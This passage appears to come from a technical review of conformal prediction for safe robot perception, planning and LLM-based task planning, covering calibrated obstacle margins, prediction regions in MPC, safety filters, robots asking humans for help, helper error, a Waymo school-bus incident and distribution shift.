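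In the conference version, *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot walked through 30 real room layouts with α = 0.15 and a margin of 0.73 metres. It avoided collisions in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for a robot using the uncalibrated boxes. Mei and colleagues report that calibration cut missed obstacles by 93.3 per cent on the real robot. When they later ran the robot more than three times as fast, its safety advantage over the baseline grew from 40 to 46.7 percentage points.

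The advantage over uncalibrated boxes is large enough to be convincing. But if 27 of 30 runs were safe, the true rate could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent, so the trials don't confirm that the robot meets its 85 per cent guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to stationary obstacles, and it depends on a planner that never enters space it doesn't know to be free, because calibration covers only objects in view.

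The permitted error is also a share of rooms, so a robot that visits a new room every day should have a valid margin in at least 85 per cent of them. A warehouse robot stays in one building, where the margin may be too small for a particular shelf on every trip. Its owner should test the margin in that building before relying on the average across rooms.

Expanding every obstacle by 0.73 metres also closes any gap of 1.46 metres or less, even before allowing for the robot's own width. Mei and colleagues recover some of this space by combining what the robot sees from different positions. At each step, the robot keeps as occupied only the space marked occupied in both its old map and its new view. In most uses of prediction sets, each such combination would add to the error rate. It doesn't here, because whenever the margin is large enough for a room, it is large enough from every position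 in that room.

Boxes also match the shape of furniture only roughly. Mei and colleagues applied the same calibration to a network that predicts the full three-dimensional shape of a scene. In simulated rooms with complicated shapes, the robot reached its goal 46 per cent more often than with calibrated boxes and still had no collisions.

### Regions for where a person will be

A robot planning around a moving worker has to forecast where the worker will be when the robot arrives. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines such forecasts with model predictive control (MPC). A robot using MPC plans its next several moves, carries out only the first, then plans again with new information.

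The method works with any trajectory predictor, including neural networks. The team runs the predictor on recorded walks and measures the distance between the predicted and actual position at each future step. Each recording gives one error for one step ahead, one for two steps ahead, and so on. From these errors the team computes a radius C_h for each step h, and the prediction set for that step is a disc of that radius around the predicted position ŷ_h. If the robot and the worker must stay at least d apart, the planner accepts a plan only when

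‖x_h − ŷ_h‖ ≥ d + C_h for every step h,

where x_h is the robot's planned position. If the worker is somewhere in the disc, no more than C_h from ŷ_h, then the distance between robot and worker is at least d.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments* presents simulations of a mobile robot and a self-driving car among other moving agents. It claims to be the first to guarantee safety in such settings without assumptions about the predictor or the environment. This claim is slightly too strong. People react to robots, but the method assumes that they move the same way whatever the robot does, as Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming*.

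### One error rate for ten steps

Suppose the team wants a 95 per cent chance that the worker stays inside the discs for ten steps in a row. If each disc had 95 per cent coverage, the chance of the worker leaving at least one could be as high as 50 per cent. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error rate, α = 0.05, by the number of steps. Each disc then has an error rate of 0.05/10 = 0.005, or 99.5 per cent coverage. The guarantee holds however the errors at different steps are related, but it requires at least 1/0.005 − 1 = 199 recorded walks.

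The team can avoid the division by giving each recorded walk a single score, its largest error over all ten steps. One threshold at α = 0.05 then covers the whole sequence, and 19 walks are enough. But forecasts get worse with time, so the largest error usually comes from the last step, and all ten discs would get nearly the same large radius. The remedy is to divide each error by a typical error for its step before taking the maximum:

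score = max over h of ‖y_h − ŷ_h‖/σ_h,

where y_h is the actual position and σ_h is the average error at step h, measured on separate data. If the average error is 0.05 metres at the first step and 0.5 metres at the tenth, a threshold of 2.4 gives discs of radius 0.12 metres and 1.2 metres. The scaling need not use averages. In their survey of conformal methods for control, Lindemann and colleagues express the threshold as the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, which lets a computer choose parameters of the score that make the regions small.

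The benefit of the single score depends on how errors at different steps are related. If they were independent, ten discs with a 0.51 per cent error rate each would together fail 5 per cent of the time, so dividing α would make the discs almost no larger than necessary. If the error were instead the same at every step, dividing α would count it ten times. For errors that are normally distributed in each direction with standard deviation σ, this would increase the radius from 2.45σ to 3.26σ, or by about a third. Real forecasts are usually closer to the second case, because a worker who turns left when the predictor expected her to go straight is further from the forecast at every later step.

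Dividing α across time steps requires many more recordings for long missions. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) explains that the earlier method guarantees safety for a whole mission by adding up the error rates of the one-step-ahead discs over all time steps. A ten-minute mission with a new plan every half second has 1,200 steps. At α = 0.05, each step may fail with a probability of about 0.00004, and the team needs at least 23,999 recordings. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments* identifies dividing α this way as a likely source of excessive caution, and the later paper reports smaller regions in its experiments. A single score for the whole mission would need only 19 recordings, though each would have to last ten minutes. The team could not get these by cutting one long recording into 19 overlapping pieces,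 because the pieces are not exchangeable with a new mission.

Some papers guarantee safety only for each step separately, as Wang and colleagues do for a car among pedestrians. With a 5 per cent error rate per step, their guarantee would allow a failure in up to half of all ten-step sequences. In their simulations, however, success rates were above 99.5 per cent.

### Filters that correct each command

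A safety filter leaves the planning to another component and changes a command only when it has to. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant. The robot may therefore approach the boundary of the safe region, but ever more slowly as h gets smaller, and at h = 0 it may not go any further. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the command the robot wanted to carry out.

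If h comes from an estimated state x̂, the robot may be unsafe while the filter computes a positive value. A prediction set gives the filter a margin for this. Suppose the true state is within a distance q of the estimate with probability 1 − α, and that h changes by at most L for each unit of distance. Then, with at least that probability,

h(x) ≥ h(x̂) − L·q,

and the filter can use the right-hand side in place of h.

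In the warehouse, let h be the distance to a standing worker minus 1 metre, so L = 1. If the estimated distance is 2 metres and γ is 1 per second, a filter with no margin for estimation error allows the robot to approach at up to 1 metre per second. With q = 0.4 metres, the limit is 0.6 metres per second.

Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, used such a filter on a simulated robot that follows another around an oval track. The follower must stay between 0.3 and 3 metres from the leader and keep it in view of a camera that sees about 44 degrees to each side. The follower's estimates are much less accurate when the leader is near the edge of the image, which is also where an error is most likely to make the follower lose sight of it.

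Suganda and Hu therefore divided the states into three zones and used 450 recorded runs to calibrate a margin for each. A run's score for a zone is the largest error while the robot was in that zone. They permitted an error rate of 1 per cent near the edge, 10 per cent in the middle zone and 45 per cent where the leader is safely in view, and they blended the margins so that the robot would not jerk at the borders between zones. They then ran 100 trials with each of four filters.

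| Margin | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One small margin everywhere, from the safest zone | 23% |
| One large margin everywhere, from the riskiest zone | 73% |
| A margin for each zone | 95% |

The large margin often failed because no command met the filter's condition, even where the leader was in no danger of leaving the picture.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the 95 per cent result. A run may pass through all three zones, so the permitted errors add up to 56 per cent, and the theorem guarantees success in only 44 per cent of runs. Suganda and Hu attribute the difference to the theorem counting every large estimation error as a failure, although most such errors happen far from the edge and do no harm. This explanation is fair, but it means the evidence for 95 per cent comes from the simulation, not from conformal prediction.

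The proof also has a weak point, because it relies on the filter to keep the adjusted h at zero or above for the estimated state at all times. The filter uses the robot's equations of motion to predict how that state will change, but an estimate from a camera can jump from one frame to the next. In this system, the estimated direction to the leader has only 21 possible values, so it jumps in steps of about 4 degrees.

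Other filters use reachability analysis to determine whether a robot can still avoid a failure. They rely on a value function V(x), the smallest safety margin the robot will have from state x onward if it takes the safest possible actions. Where V is zero or negative, no action can prevent a failure. Computing V exactly takes too long for complex robots, so designers often train a network to approximate it, along with a safe policy. The network may overestimate V.

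Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, measure how much the network overestimates safety on calibration runs. From one randomly chosen state in each run, they simulate the robot switching to its learned safe policy and compare the result with the network's value. The score is the size of the overestimate, or zero if there is none. In operation, the filter predicts the next state under the robot's normal controller and subtracts the calibrated amount q from the network's value there. The robot proceeds if the result is positive and otherwise switches to the safe policy. If q is 0.3, for example, the robot proceeds when the network gives 0.5 and switches when it gives 0.2.

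This bound is more useful than a bound on the network's error in computing V because it applies to the robot's actual fallback rather than an ideal one. But adding q makes the robot switch earlier, so it visits different states from those in the calibration runs. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and calibrate again on complete runs of the finished system, scoring each run by its smallest safety margin. If 99 such runs all stay safe, a new run that is exchangeable with them has at most a 1-in-100 chance of coming closer to failure than all of them. A team that can carry out those runs gets a guarantee about whole trips.

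### When coverage prevents a collision

A prediction set describes where things are, but it prevents a collision only if the robot can always act on it. To do that, the robot needs a feasible plan at every step, a limit on how far it strays from the plan, and a safe way to stop if it finds no plan.

Let e be the largest distance between the robot's planned and actual positions. If the planner adds e to the required distance, then whenever the person is inside the prediction set,

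actual distance ≥ planned distance to ŷ − e − C ≥ (d + e + C) − e − C = d.

For a robot of radius 0.4 metres, a person of radius 0.3 metres, a tracking error of 0.1 metres and a prediction disc of radius 0.4 metres, the robot's centre has to stay at least 1.2 metres from the person's predicted position. If the planner left out the tracking error, the guarantee would not hold whenever a wet floor pushed the robot 10 centimetres off its planned path.

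The planner also enforces the inequality only at the moments it checks. Suppose it checks every half second while the robot and the worker approach each other at a combined 2.5 metres per second. Their closest approach could fall a quarter of a second from the nearest check, and the gap can change by about 0.6 metres in that time. The planner needs shorter steps or a larger d to allow for this.

A feasible plan at one step doesn't ensure that there will be one at the next, when the predictor makes a new forecast, the discs move, and the robot may be inside one. A controller is recursively feasible if a feasible plan at the start implies a feasible plan at every later step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC* claims to present the first method that combines this property with a probabilistic safety guarantee for arbitrary trajectory predictors. Its missions have a fixed end, and each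 new plan covers only the time that remains. If the discs computed at the start cover the worker until the end of the mission, the rest of the original plan stays acceptable, so the robot can always fall back on it when the newest discs leave no room.

A robot without a fixed end to its mission has to fall back on stopping. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres to stop, so each plan has to end with the robot braking to a complete stop without entering any disc. The robot must also be safe once it has stopped. A slow robot in a warehouse aisle usually is, but a drone with failing motors can't stop in mid-air, and a car can't safely stop on a motorway.

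The probability of a collision is at most α if all these conditions hold. It may be much lower, because a person outside the disc is often far from the robot. If any condition fails, the coverage guarantee no longer bounds the probability of a collision.

### Robots that can't move

If prediction sets are large enough, every path crosses one and the robot stands still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A stationary robot rarely hits anyone, so a buyer can't detect this problem from a safety figure alone and should also ask how often the robot reaches its goal and how long it takes.

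In an aisle 3 metres wide with a worker in the middle, the centre of the robot can't come closer than 0.4 metres to a shelf, so it can pass the worker at a distance of at most 1.1 metres. With the disc for ten steps ahead, which has a radius of 1.2 metres, the robot would have to stay 2.0 metres away, and the planner reports that the aisle is blocked. With the disc for one step ahead, which has a radius of 0.12 metres, 0.92 metres is enough. The robot would have room to pass once it got close, because it would then have a fresh forecast. But a planner that requires its whole plan to be safe under the present forecast doesn't take future forecasts into account. The robot can still make progress by planning to stop just short of the worker and then observing the worker again, but its approach will be slow.

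A shorter planning horizon also makes the robot less hesitant, but it is safe only if the robot can still stop within it. Once the horizon is as short as stopping allows, the team can reduce caution further only by making the sets smaller. Accepting a higher α shrinks the sets but increases the risk for everyone the robot meets. A better predictor or a nonconformity score that depends on context can shrink them without increasing that risk.

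Kumar and colleagues tested such a score in their simulations of robots with impaired sensing. A small network took as input 20 features of each point along a path, such as the passage's width and the number of nearby obstacles, and computed a safety margin for that point. Calibration then adjusted all the margins by the same amount.

| Margin | Success rate | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from conformal prediction | 87.8% | 12.2% |
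| Context-dependent | 91.5% | 4.5% |

In a simulated shopping mall, the planner with no margin failed in 24.4 per cent of trials. The context-dependent margin cut the failure rate to 9.6 per cent and lengthened paths by 3.9 per cent, while the fixed margin lengthened them by 9.2 per cent. In the offices, trips with the context-dependent margin took 8 per cent less time than trips with the fixed margin.

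The network achieved this by letting the robot go closer to obstacles where it estimated the risk to be low. The robot, which had a radius of 0.17 metres, spent 2.9 per cent of its path within 0.20 metres of an obstacle, compared with 1.8 per cent with the fixed margin. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the obstacle might move, as a person could, and these tests did not include people.

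The guarantee is also weaker than the success rates may suggest. Kumar and colleagues calibrate on individual points along a path, so coverage is an average over points. An office path has about 36 points, so even if the margin were too small at only 1 per cent of points, up to 36 per cent of such paths could contain one of them. Their formula for the calibrated adjustment also seems to subtract the two margins in the wrong order for the coverage they claim, which may be a misprint. A team that adopts the method should recompute the adjustment using one score per path, the largest shortfall at any of its points.

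Context-dependent scores and separate zones let the robot be more cautious where it needs to be and less cautious elsewhere, but they can't remove real uncertainty. If a worker at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, the prediction set should cover both directions. Two small regions are better than a single disc centered between them, because the disc would also cover the space in between, where she is unlikely to go. If the two regions still block both ways, the robot has to wait until she moves or ask her which way she is going.

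## Asking a person when the set holds more than one answer

A robot that can't tell which way a worker will turn can ask her. Asking matters even more when it's unclear what a person wants. If someone tells a warehouse robot to take "the box" to the packing table and the robot sees two boxes, a better camera won't help. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) observes that a robot can't verify which action the user means by an ambiguous instruction. The robot can still limit how often it guesses wrong.

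In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed a rule that later systems have built on. Their method, KnowNo, has the robot act when its prediction set contains one action and ask a person when the set contains several. To their knowledge, KnowNo was the first use of conformal prediction for planning from language.

### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo has four steps.

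1. A large language model, a network trained to continue text, receives a description of the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples. It writes possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model receives the list and has to name the correct option. Its probabilities for the five letters, scaled to add up to 1, are the scores.
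3. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is the threshold from the calibration data.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it presents them to a person, who picks the right one or halts the robot if the right one is missing. If the right option is E, the person states the action.

A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a long description of an action tends to score lower than a short one, however sensible the action is. The multiple-choice format removes this effect of length by scoring a single letter for each option.

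Suppose the instruction is "place the bowl in the microwave", there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, and the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.20. If the model gives 0.52 to the plastic bowl and 0.37 to the metal one, the robot asks. If the instruction names the plastic bowl and the model gives that option 0.94, the robot goes ahead. (These probabilities are invented, but the bowls are Ren and colleagues' example, chosen because metal in a microwave can start a fire.)

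Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios in which someone had marked the right option. For tasks with one step, the labelling took about an hour and a half. Like Mei and colleagues, they set the method's error rate below the permitted one, to be 99 per cent confident that calibrating on their particular set of scenarios would give the required coverage.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot's plan is wrong only when the set leaves out the right action. Coverage of 1 − α then gives a success rate of at least 1 − α.

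### Tasks with several steps

In a longer task, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks. Each task's nonconformity score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct action at any step. For a three-step task with probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, the score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They compute the threshold q from these scores, and the robot uses it at every step.

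Like the single score for a whole recorded walk, this threshold covers all the steps together. In the calibration tasks, all the earlier actions were correct, so the robot faces the same kind of situation as long as it has made no mistake. After a mistake it may face something quite different, but the task already counts as a failure by then, so the guarantee still holds.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that exchangeability is less plausible in sequential settings. Calibrating on whole tasks handles dependence between steps within a task, but new tasks must still resemble the calibration tasks.

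### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues first simulated a robot arm that moved blocks and bowls. The instructions were vague about an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl", when the person had a particular side in mind). The target was 85 per cent, and each method ran 200 trials in each setting. KnowNo came closest to the target overall.

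One baseline, Simple Set, works like adaptive prediction sets (APS), except that the designer picks the total probability instead of calibrating it. KnowNo needed up to 24 per cent less human help than Simple Set for the same success rate. Another baseline queried the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and used the frequency of each answer as its score. It sometimes did well, but it needed 20 times the computation, and in some scenarios the right answer never came up.

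They then tested two real robots. An arm sorted three toy food items by a person's tastes, with a target of 75 per cent, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched or threw away objects, with a target of 85 per cent. For a fair comparison, they tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
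|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the sorting test, 76 per cent of Simple Set's plans were correct at a nominal level of 58 per cent. At a nominal level of 75 per cent, it would have asked for help at 87 per cent of steps. A designer could find the right nominal level by trial and error, but that would be calibration without the coverage guarantee.

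The kitchen robot met its target for correct plans but completed only 76 per cent of its tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. It does not cover failures such as dropping a bottle or the camera software not detecting a bowl.

Both robots also asked for help often. The sorting robot needed it at least once in 92 per cent of its 50 trials. Ren and colleagues made the tasks ambiguous on purpose and gave the sorting model only some of the person's preferences, so clearer instructions would presumably lead to fewer questions. The number of questions also depends on the quality of the model. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the planner still reached its target in the kitchen scenarios, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of them.

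### Mistakes that nobody reviews

The success rate doesn't distinguish between two kinds of failure. If the set contains several wrong actions, a person reviews them and can halt the robot, but if it contains a single wrong action, the robot carries it out unchecked. In the kitchen test, the robot acted without help in 33 per cent of cases, and 13 per cent of plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from the cases without help, the robot would have been wrong in about 39 per cent of those cases. Ren and colleagues don't give this breakdown, and a buyer should ask for it.

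A team can use conformal risk control to directly limit the rate of unreviewed mistakes. The loss is 1 if the robot acts alone and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method requires that the loss never rise as options are added to the set. This holds if the set always includes the most probable option, because adding options can then turn a wrong action into a question but never the reverse. The robot would ask only as often as needed to keep unreviewed mistakes within the limit. The person would have to be ready to supply an action missing from the set.

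### Asking less often

Most of the later work tries to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, do so by training the language model further with the prediction sets in mind. Ordinary training rewards a high probability on the correct action, whether or not a rival action also passes the threshold. They add a penalty for each training example, roughly

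penalty = max(p_rival − (1 − q), 0) if p_correct ≥ 1 − q, and 0 otherwise,

where p_rival is the highest probability of any wrong action. With a cut-off of 0.20, a correct action at 0.55 and a rival at 0.35 give a penalty of 0.15, which pushes the rival down towards the cut-off. If the correct action is itself below the cut-off, there is no penalty and the training concentrates on raising it. The threshold moves as the model changes, so they recompute it at intervals during training and then calibrate the finished model in the usual way. In simulated grid worlds, *CoFineLLM* asked for help less often than models trained without this penalty or with an older version of it.

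A robot can also look again before it asks. *CovNav* (2026), a paper on robots that search for objects, describes a follow-up to KnowNo in which a robot answers questions about its surroundings and uses the size of its prediction set to decide when to explore further. Exploring helps when the missing information is somewhere in the building, but it won't reveal which box the user meant.

### When the model's probabilities are hidden

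KnowNo needs the model's probability for each letter, and companies that sell access to a language model often don't provide it. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead asks the model the same question several times, merges answers that mean the same thing, and uses each answer's share of the total as its score. If 14 of 20 replies name the red box and 6 name the blue one, the scores are 0.70 and 0.30. These shares are a crude measure of confidence, but conformal prediction can calibrate any score.

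This approach has the same weakness that Ren and colleagues found in their baseline of 20 queries. If the model never produces an answer, no threshold can add that answer to the set, just as no threshold can recover a person for whom the detector proposes no box. The team then needs more samples or a better model.

Another substitute is a confidence score that the model generates when prompted. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) includes a kitchen-robot prompt that requests the model's confidence in an action as a percentage. A team could calibrate these percentages as well, but if the model outputs "90 per cent" for nearly every action, they won't separate clear instructions from ambiguous ones, and the robot will ask too often or fail to meet its target.

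Sundarsingh and colleagues' system also consults a second language model before asking the user for help. The system translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "first pick up the red box, then go to storage", building each formula piece by piece. When the first model's set has several candidates, the second model produces its own set, and the system keeps only the candidates in both. It asks the user only if several are left, and if one is left, it uses that one. This cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help at least once from 36.5 to 4 per cent.

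Intersecting two models' prediction sets keeps the right answer only if both sets contain it. If each set is calibrated separately to miss the right answer in at most 5 per cent of cases, the intersection could lose it in up to 10 per cent, so the two models have to be calibrated together. A second model is also more useful for translation, where the instruction usually has a definite meaning, than for an ambiguous instruction such as "the box". If both models happen to choose the red box, the robot will stop asking without having learned which box the user wants.

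### Teams of robots

Wang, He and Kantaros (2024), in *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction*, extend KnowNo to teams of robots. Their planner, S-ATLAS, has the robots choose actions in turn rather than selecting one joint action for the whole team, since five robots with 10 possible actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions. Each robot's language model receives the task and the choices made so far, and each robot gets its own prediction set, so a user can see which robot is unsure.

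If a robot's set contains several actions, the team first tries to resolve the uncertainty without a person by restarting the round in a different order. Suppose two warehouse robots have to fetch a pallet and sweep an aisle, and the robot that chooses first could do either. If the other robot is next to the pallet and chooses first instead, it will probably fetch it, leaving only the sweeping. If a robot is still uncertain after a fixed number of reorderings, it asks a person. When a robot "asks" another robot, it gets a new context for its own decision, but the other robot doesn't check its answer.

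Each new order is another chance for a wrong action to end up alone in a set. If the calibration covered one order at a 5 per cent error rate, three orders could together fail in up to 15 per cent of cases. A team that allows reordering should therefore calibrate for all the orders it may use. S-ATLAS also assumes that the robots carry out every action without error.

### When the helper is wrong

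Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the person helps faithfully, and they leave human error to future work. *CoFineLLM* and *ConformalNL2LTL* likewise rely on the user to pick the correct option when it is in the set.

Let r be the share of cases that the robot refers to a person and h the share of those that the person gets wrong. The plan can fail only if the set leaves out the right action or the robot asks and gets a wrong answer. The probability that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which is known as the union bound. Therefore

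P(success) ≥ 1 − α − r·h.

Suppose the set covers the right action with probability 0.95, the robot refers half of all cases to a helper, and the helper is right in 90 per cent of those. The lower bound on success falls from 0.95 to 1 − 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.90. Actual success may be higher, because some of the helper's mistakes may come in cases where the right action was already missing from the set, but the team can't guarantee more than 0.90 from these figures.

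Lowering α doesn't solve this, because it makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more questions. The table below uses invented referral rates and a helper who is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

| α | Cases referred | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 87% |
| 5% | 50% | 90% |
| 2% | 70% | 91% |
| 1% | 90% | 90% |

Lowering α below about 0.02 weakens the bound, because the helper's errors on the extra questions outweigh the gain in coverage. A robot that referred every case would be as reliable as its helper. To guarantee 95 per cent reliability with α = 0.03 and 60 per cent of cases referred, the team would need a helper who is wrong at most 3.3 per cent of the time.

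A helper's mistakes weaken the guarantee more on long tasks, because each question is another chance for a wrong answer. If every sorting trial had three steps, a request rate of 58 per cent per step would mean an average of 1.74 questions per trial. A helper who was wrong 10 per cent of the time would then reduce the guarantee from 75 to about 58 per cent.

The team can avoid adding up separate error rates by testing the robot and its helpers together. Completing 59 independent tasks without a failure is again enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 5 per cent. The helpers in the test should be the people who will do the job, with their usual workload, because how people respond to prediction sets is an empirical question.

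The value of h also depends on what the robot asks. In KnowNo's tests, the person who gave the instruction also answers the question, and people are seldom wrong about which bowl they meant. A remote worker who has to judge a fact from a video feed may have less information than the robot and can easily be wrong.

### A school bus in Austin

A wrong answer of this kind sent a driverless car past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car, operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, was empty and coming the other way. It was the first vehicle to stop.

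The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other passenger vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed.

No source shows that Waymo uses conformal prediction sets, so the case is evidence about the handover from machine to person, not about the method. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that this handover works. The car stopped, detected its own uncertainty and asked about the right thing, as a cautious robot should, but the agent's wrong answer undid that caution. The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the answer doesn't show which of these the agent got wrong.

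Earlier incidents had a different cause. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, traces them to an August 2025 software release. When a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, about eight weeks before the January incident.

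Both agencies are still investigating. The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and has not yet determined a probable cause. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report in early 2027.

NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 6, 2026, to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query replaces an evaluation that began in October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing and press reports. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was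 complete, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. Opening a query doesn't mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. A fix to the car's reasoning wouldn't necessarily prevent a wrong answer from a remote agent, so it matters how many of the later incidents involved one.

A car can weigh the agent's answer against its own estimate instead of treating the answer as final. Suppose the car had put the probability of active signals at 90 per cent, and agents are right 90 per cent of the time whichever answer is true. (Neither figure is public.) A "No" is nine times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so it lowers the odds of active signals from 9 to 1 to 1 to 1. Even if a second agent independently said "No", the probability would be 10 per cent. That is far above the 0.1 per cent threshold for waiting that applies if wrongly passing a school bus is 1,000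 times as bad as waiting needlessly. With those numbers, the car should have waited for the stop arms to fold in, whatever the agent said.

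## What happens to the guarantee when conditions change

Every guarantee so far assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration examples. This assumption can fail in several ways, and no single method fixes them all. The surroundings may change, successive camera frames may resemble one another, the robot may meet a hazard that nobody recorded, or people may behave differently when the robot is there.

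### Four ways to lose coverage

Suppose the warehouse company moves its robot to a second building with dimmer lights. The robot's prediction sets leave out the true label on 5 per cent of bright images and 30 per cent of dim ones. In the first building, one image in five was dim, so the error rate was 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent. In the second, half the images are dim, so the error rate rises to 17.5 per cent, even though the network and the threshold are the same.

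Tumu, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *AdaptNC*, measured losses of this kind in simulation, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. In one test, a drone's motors slowly degraded, and regions calibrated only once contained its future position just 60.1 per cent of the time. A shift can also make a robot needlessly cautious. In another test, where a robot located itself by the strength of wireless signals, which varied over time, the fixed regions had 97.1 per cent coverage but were more than three times as large as regions that adapted.

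Camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so 1,000 of them contain far less information than 1,000 separate encounters. Suppose a team calibrates on 21 encounters with 50 frames each and, as an extreme case, all the frames in an encounter have the same score. The threshold for 90 per cent coverage is the 946th smallest of the 1,050 scores, which belongs to the 19th encounter when the 21 are ranked from lowest score to highest. A new encounter is equally likely to take any of the 22 places in the ranking, so its chance of coverage is 19/22, or 86 per cent. Coverage also varies more between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points instead of the 0.9 expected from 1,050 independent frames. In operation, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames. A robot that misreads a crouching worker in one frame will probably misread her in the next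 ten, so checking those frames gives little extra protection.

When frames from the same encounter are similar, the solution is to compute one score for the whole encounter, as with whole walks, rooms and tasks. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) computes one score per mission for a team of robots, whose errors within a mission may depend on one another in any way. If at least four of five robots must keep their tracking errors within bounds, the score is the fourth smallest of the five robots' worst errors. The missions must still be independent and come from the same distribution.

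Hazards missing from the calibration data hardly affect the coverage figure. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person lying on the floor, and no calibration image shows such a person. Even if the robot misses every one of them, overall coverage falls only from 90 to about 89.9 per cent. Feldman and colleagues' warning system had a related problem when flights began in a part of the room that had no crashes in the calibration data.

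Coverage can fall almost to zero when people react to the robot. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a pedestrian who moved away from a nearby car. Prediction regions calibrated on pedestrians who did not react to the car should have contained 90 per cent of the walks, but they contained almost none.

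### Reweighting the calibration data

In the second building, dim images should count for more than they did in the original calibration. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration image the weight

w(x) = p_new(x)/p_old(x),

where p_new and p_old are the densities of images like x under the new and old conditions. A bright image gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a dim one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The threshold is the smallest q for which

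total weight of calibration images with scores up to q ≥ (1 − α) × (total weight of all calibration images + weight of the new image).

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary rule. If no q is large enough, the set includes every label.

With the correct weights, the robot again has at least 90 per cent coverage on average in the second building. But *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that this kind of reweighting assumes that only the distribution of inputs has changed. A given dim image must be as likely to show a person in the second building as in the first. The old data must also include every kind of image that occurs in the second building, because no weight can make up for a missing kind.

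The team also has to know the ratio of densities. It can count bright and dim images, but two buildings can look different to a camera in too many ways to count. For a new building, the team would have to estimate the ratio, for instance by training a classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, and errors in that estimate can reduce coverage.

Unequal weights also reduce the amount of useful data. By the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw², 800 bright and 200 dim images with these weights are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been dim, those 10 would need much larger weights, and the whole set would be equivalent to about 40.

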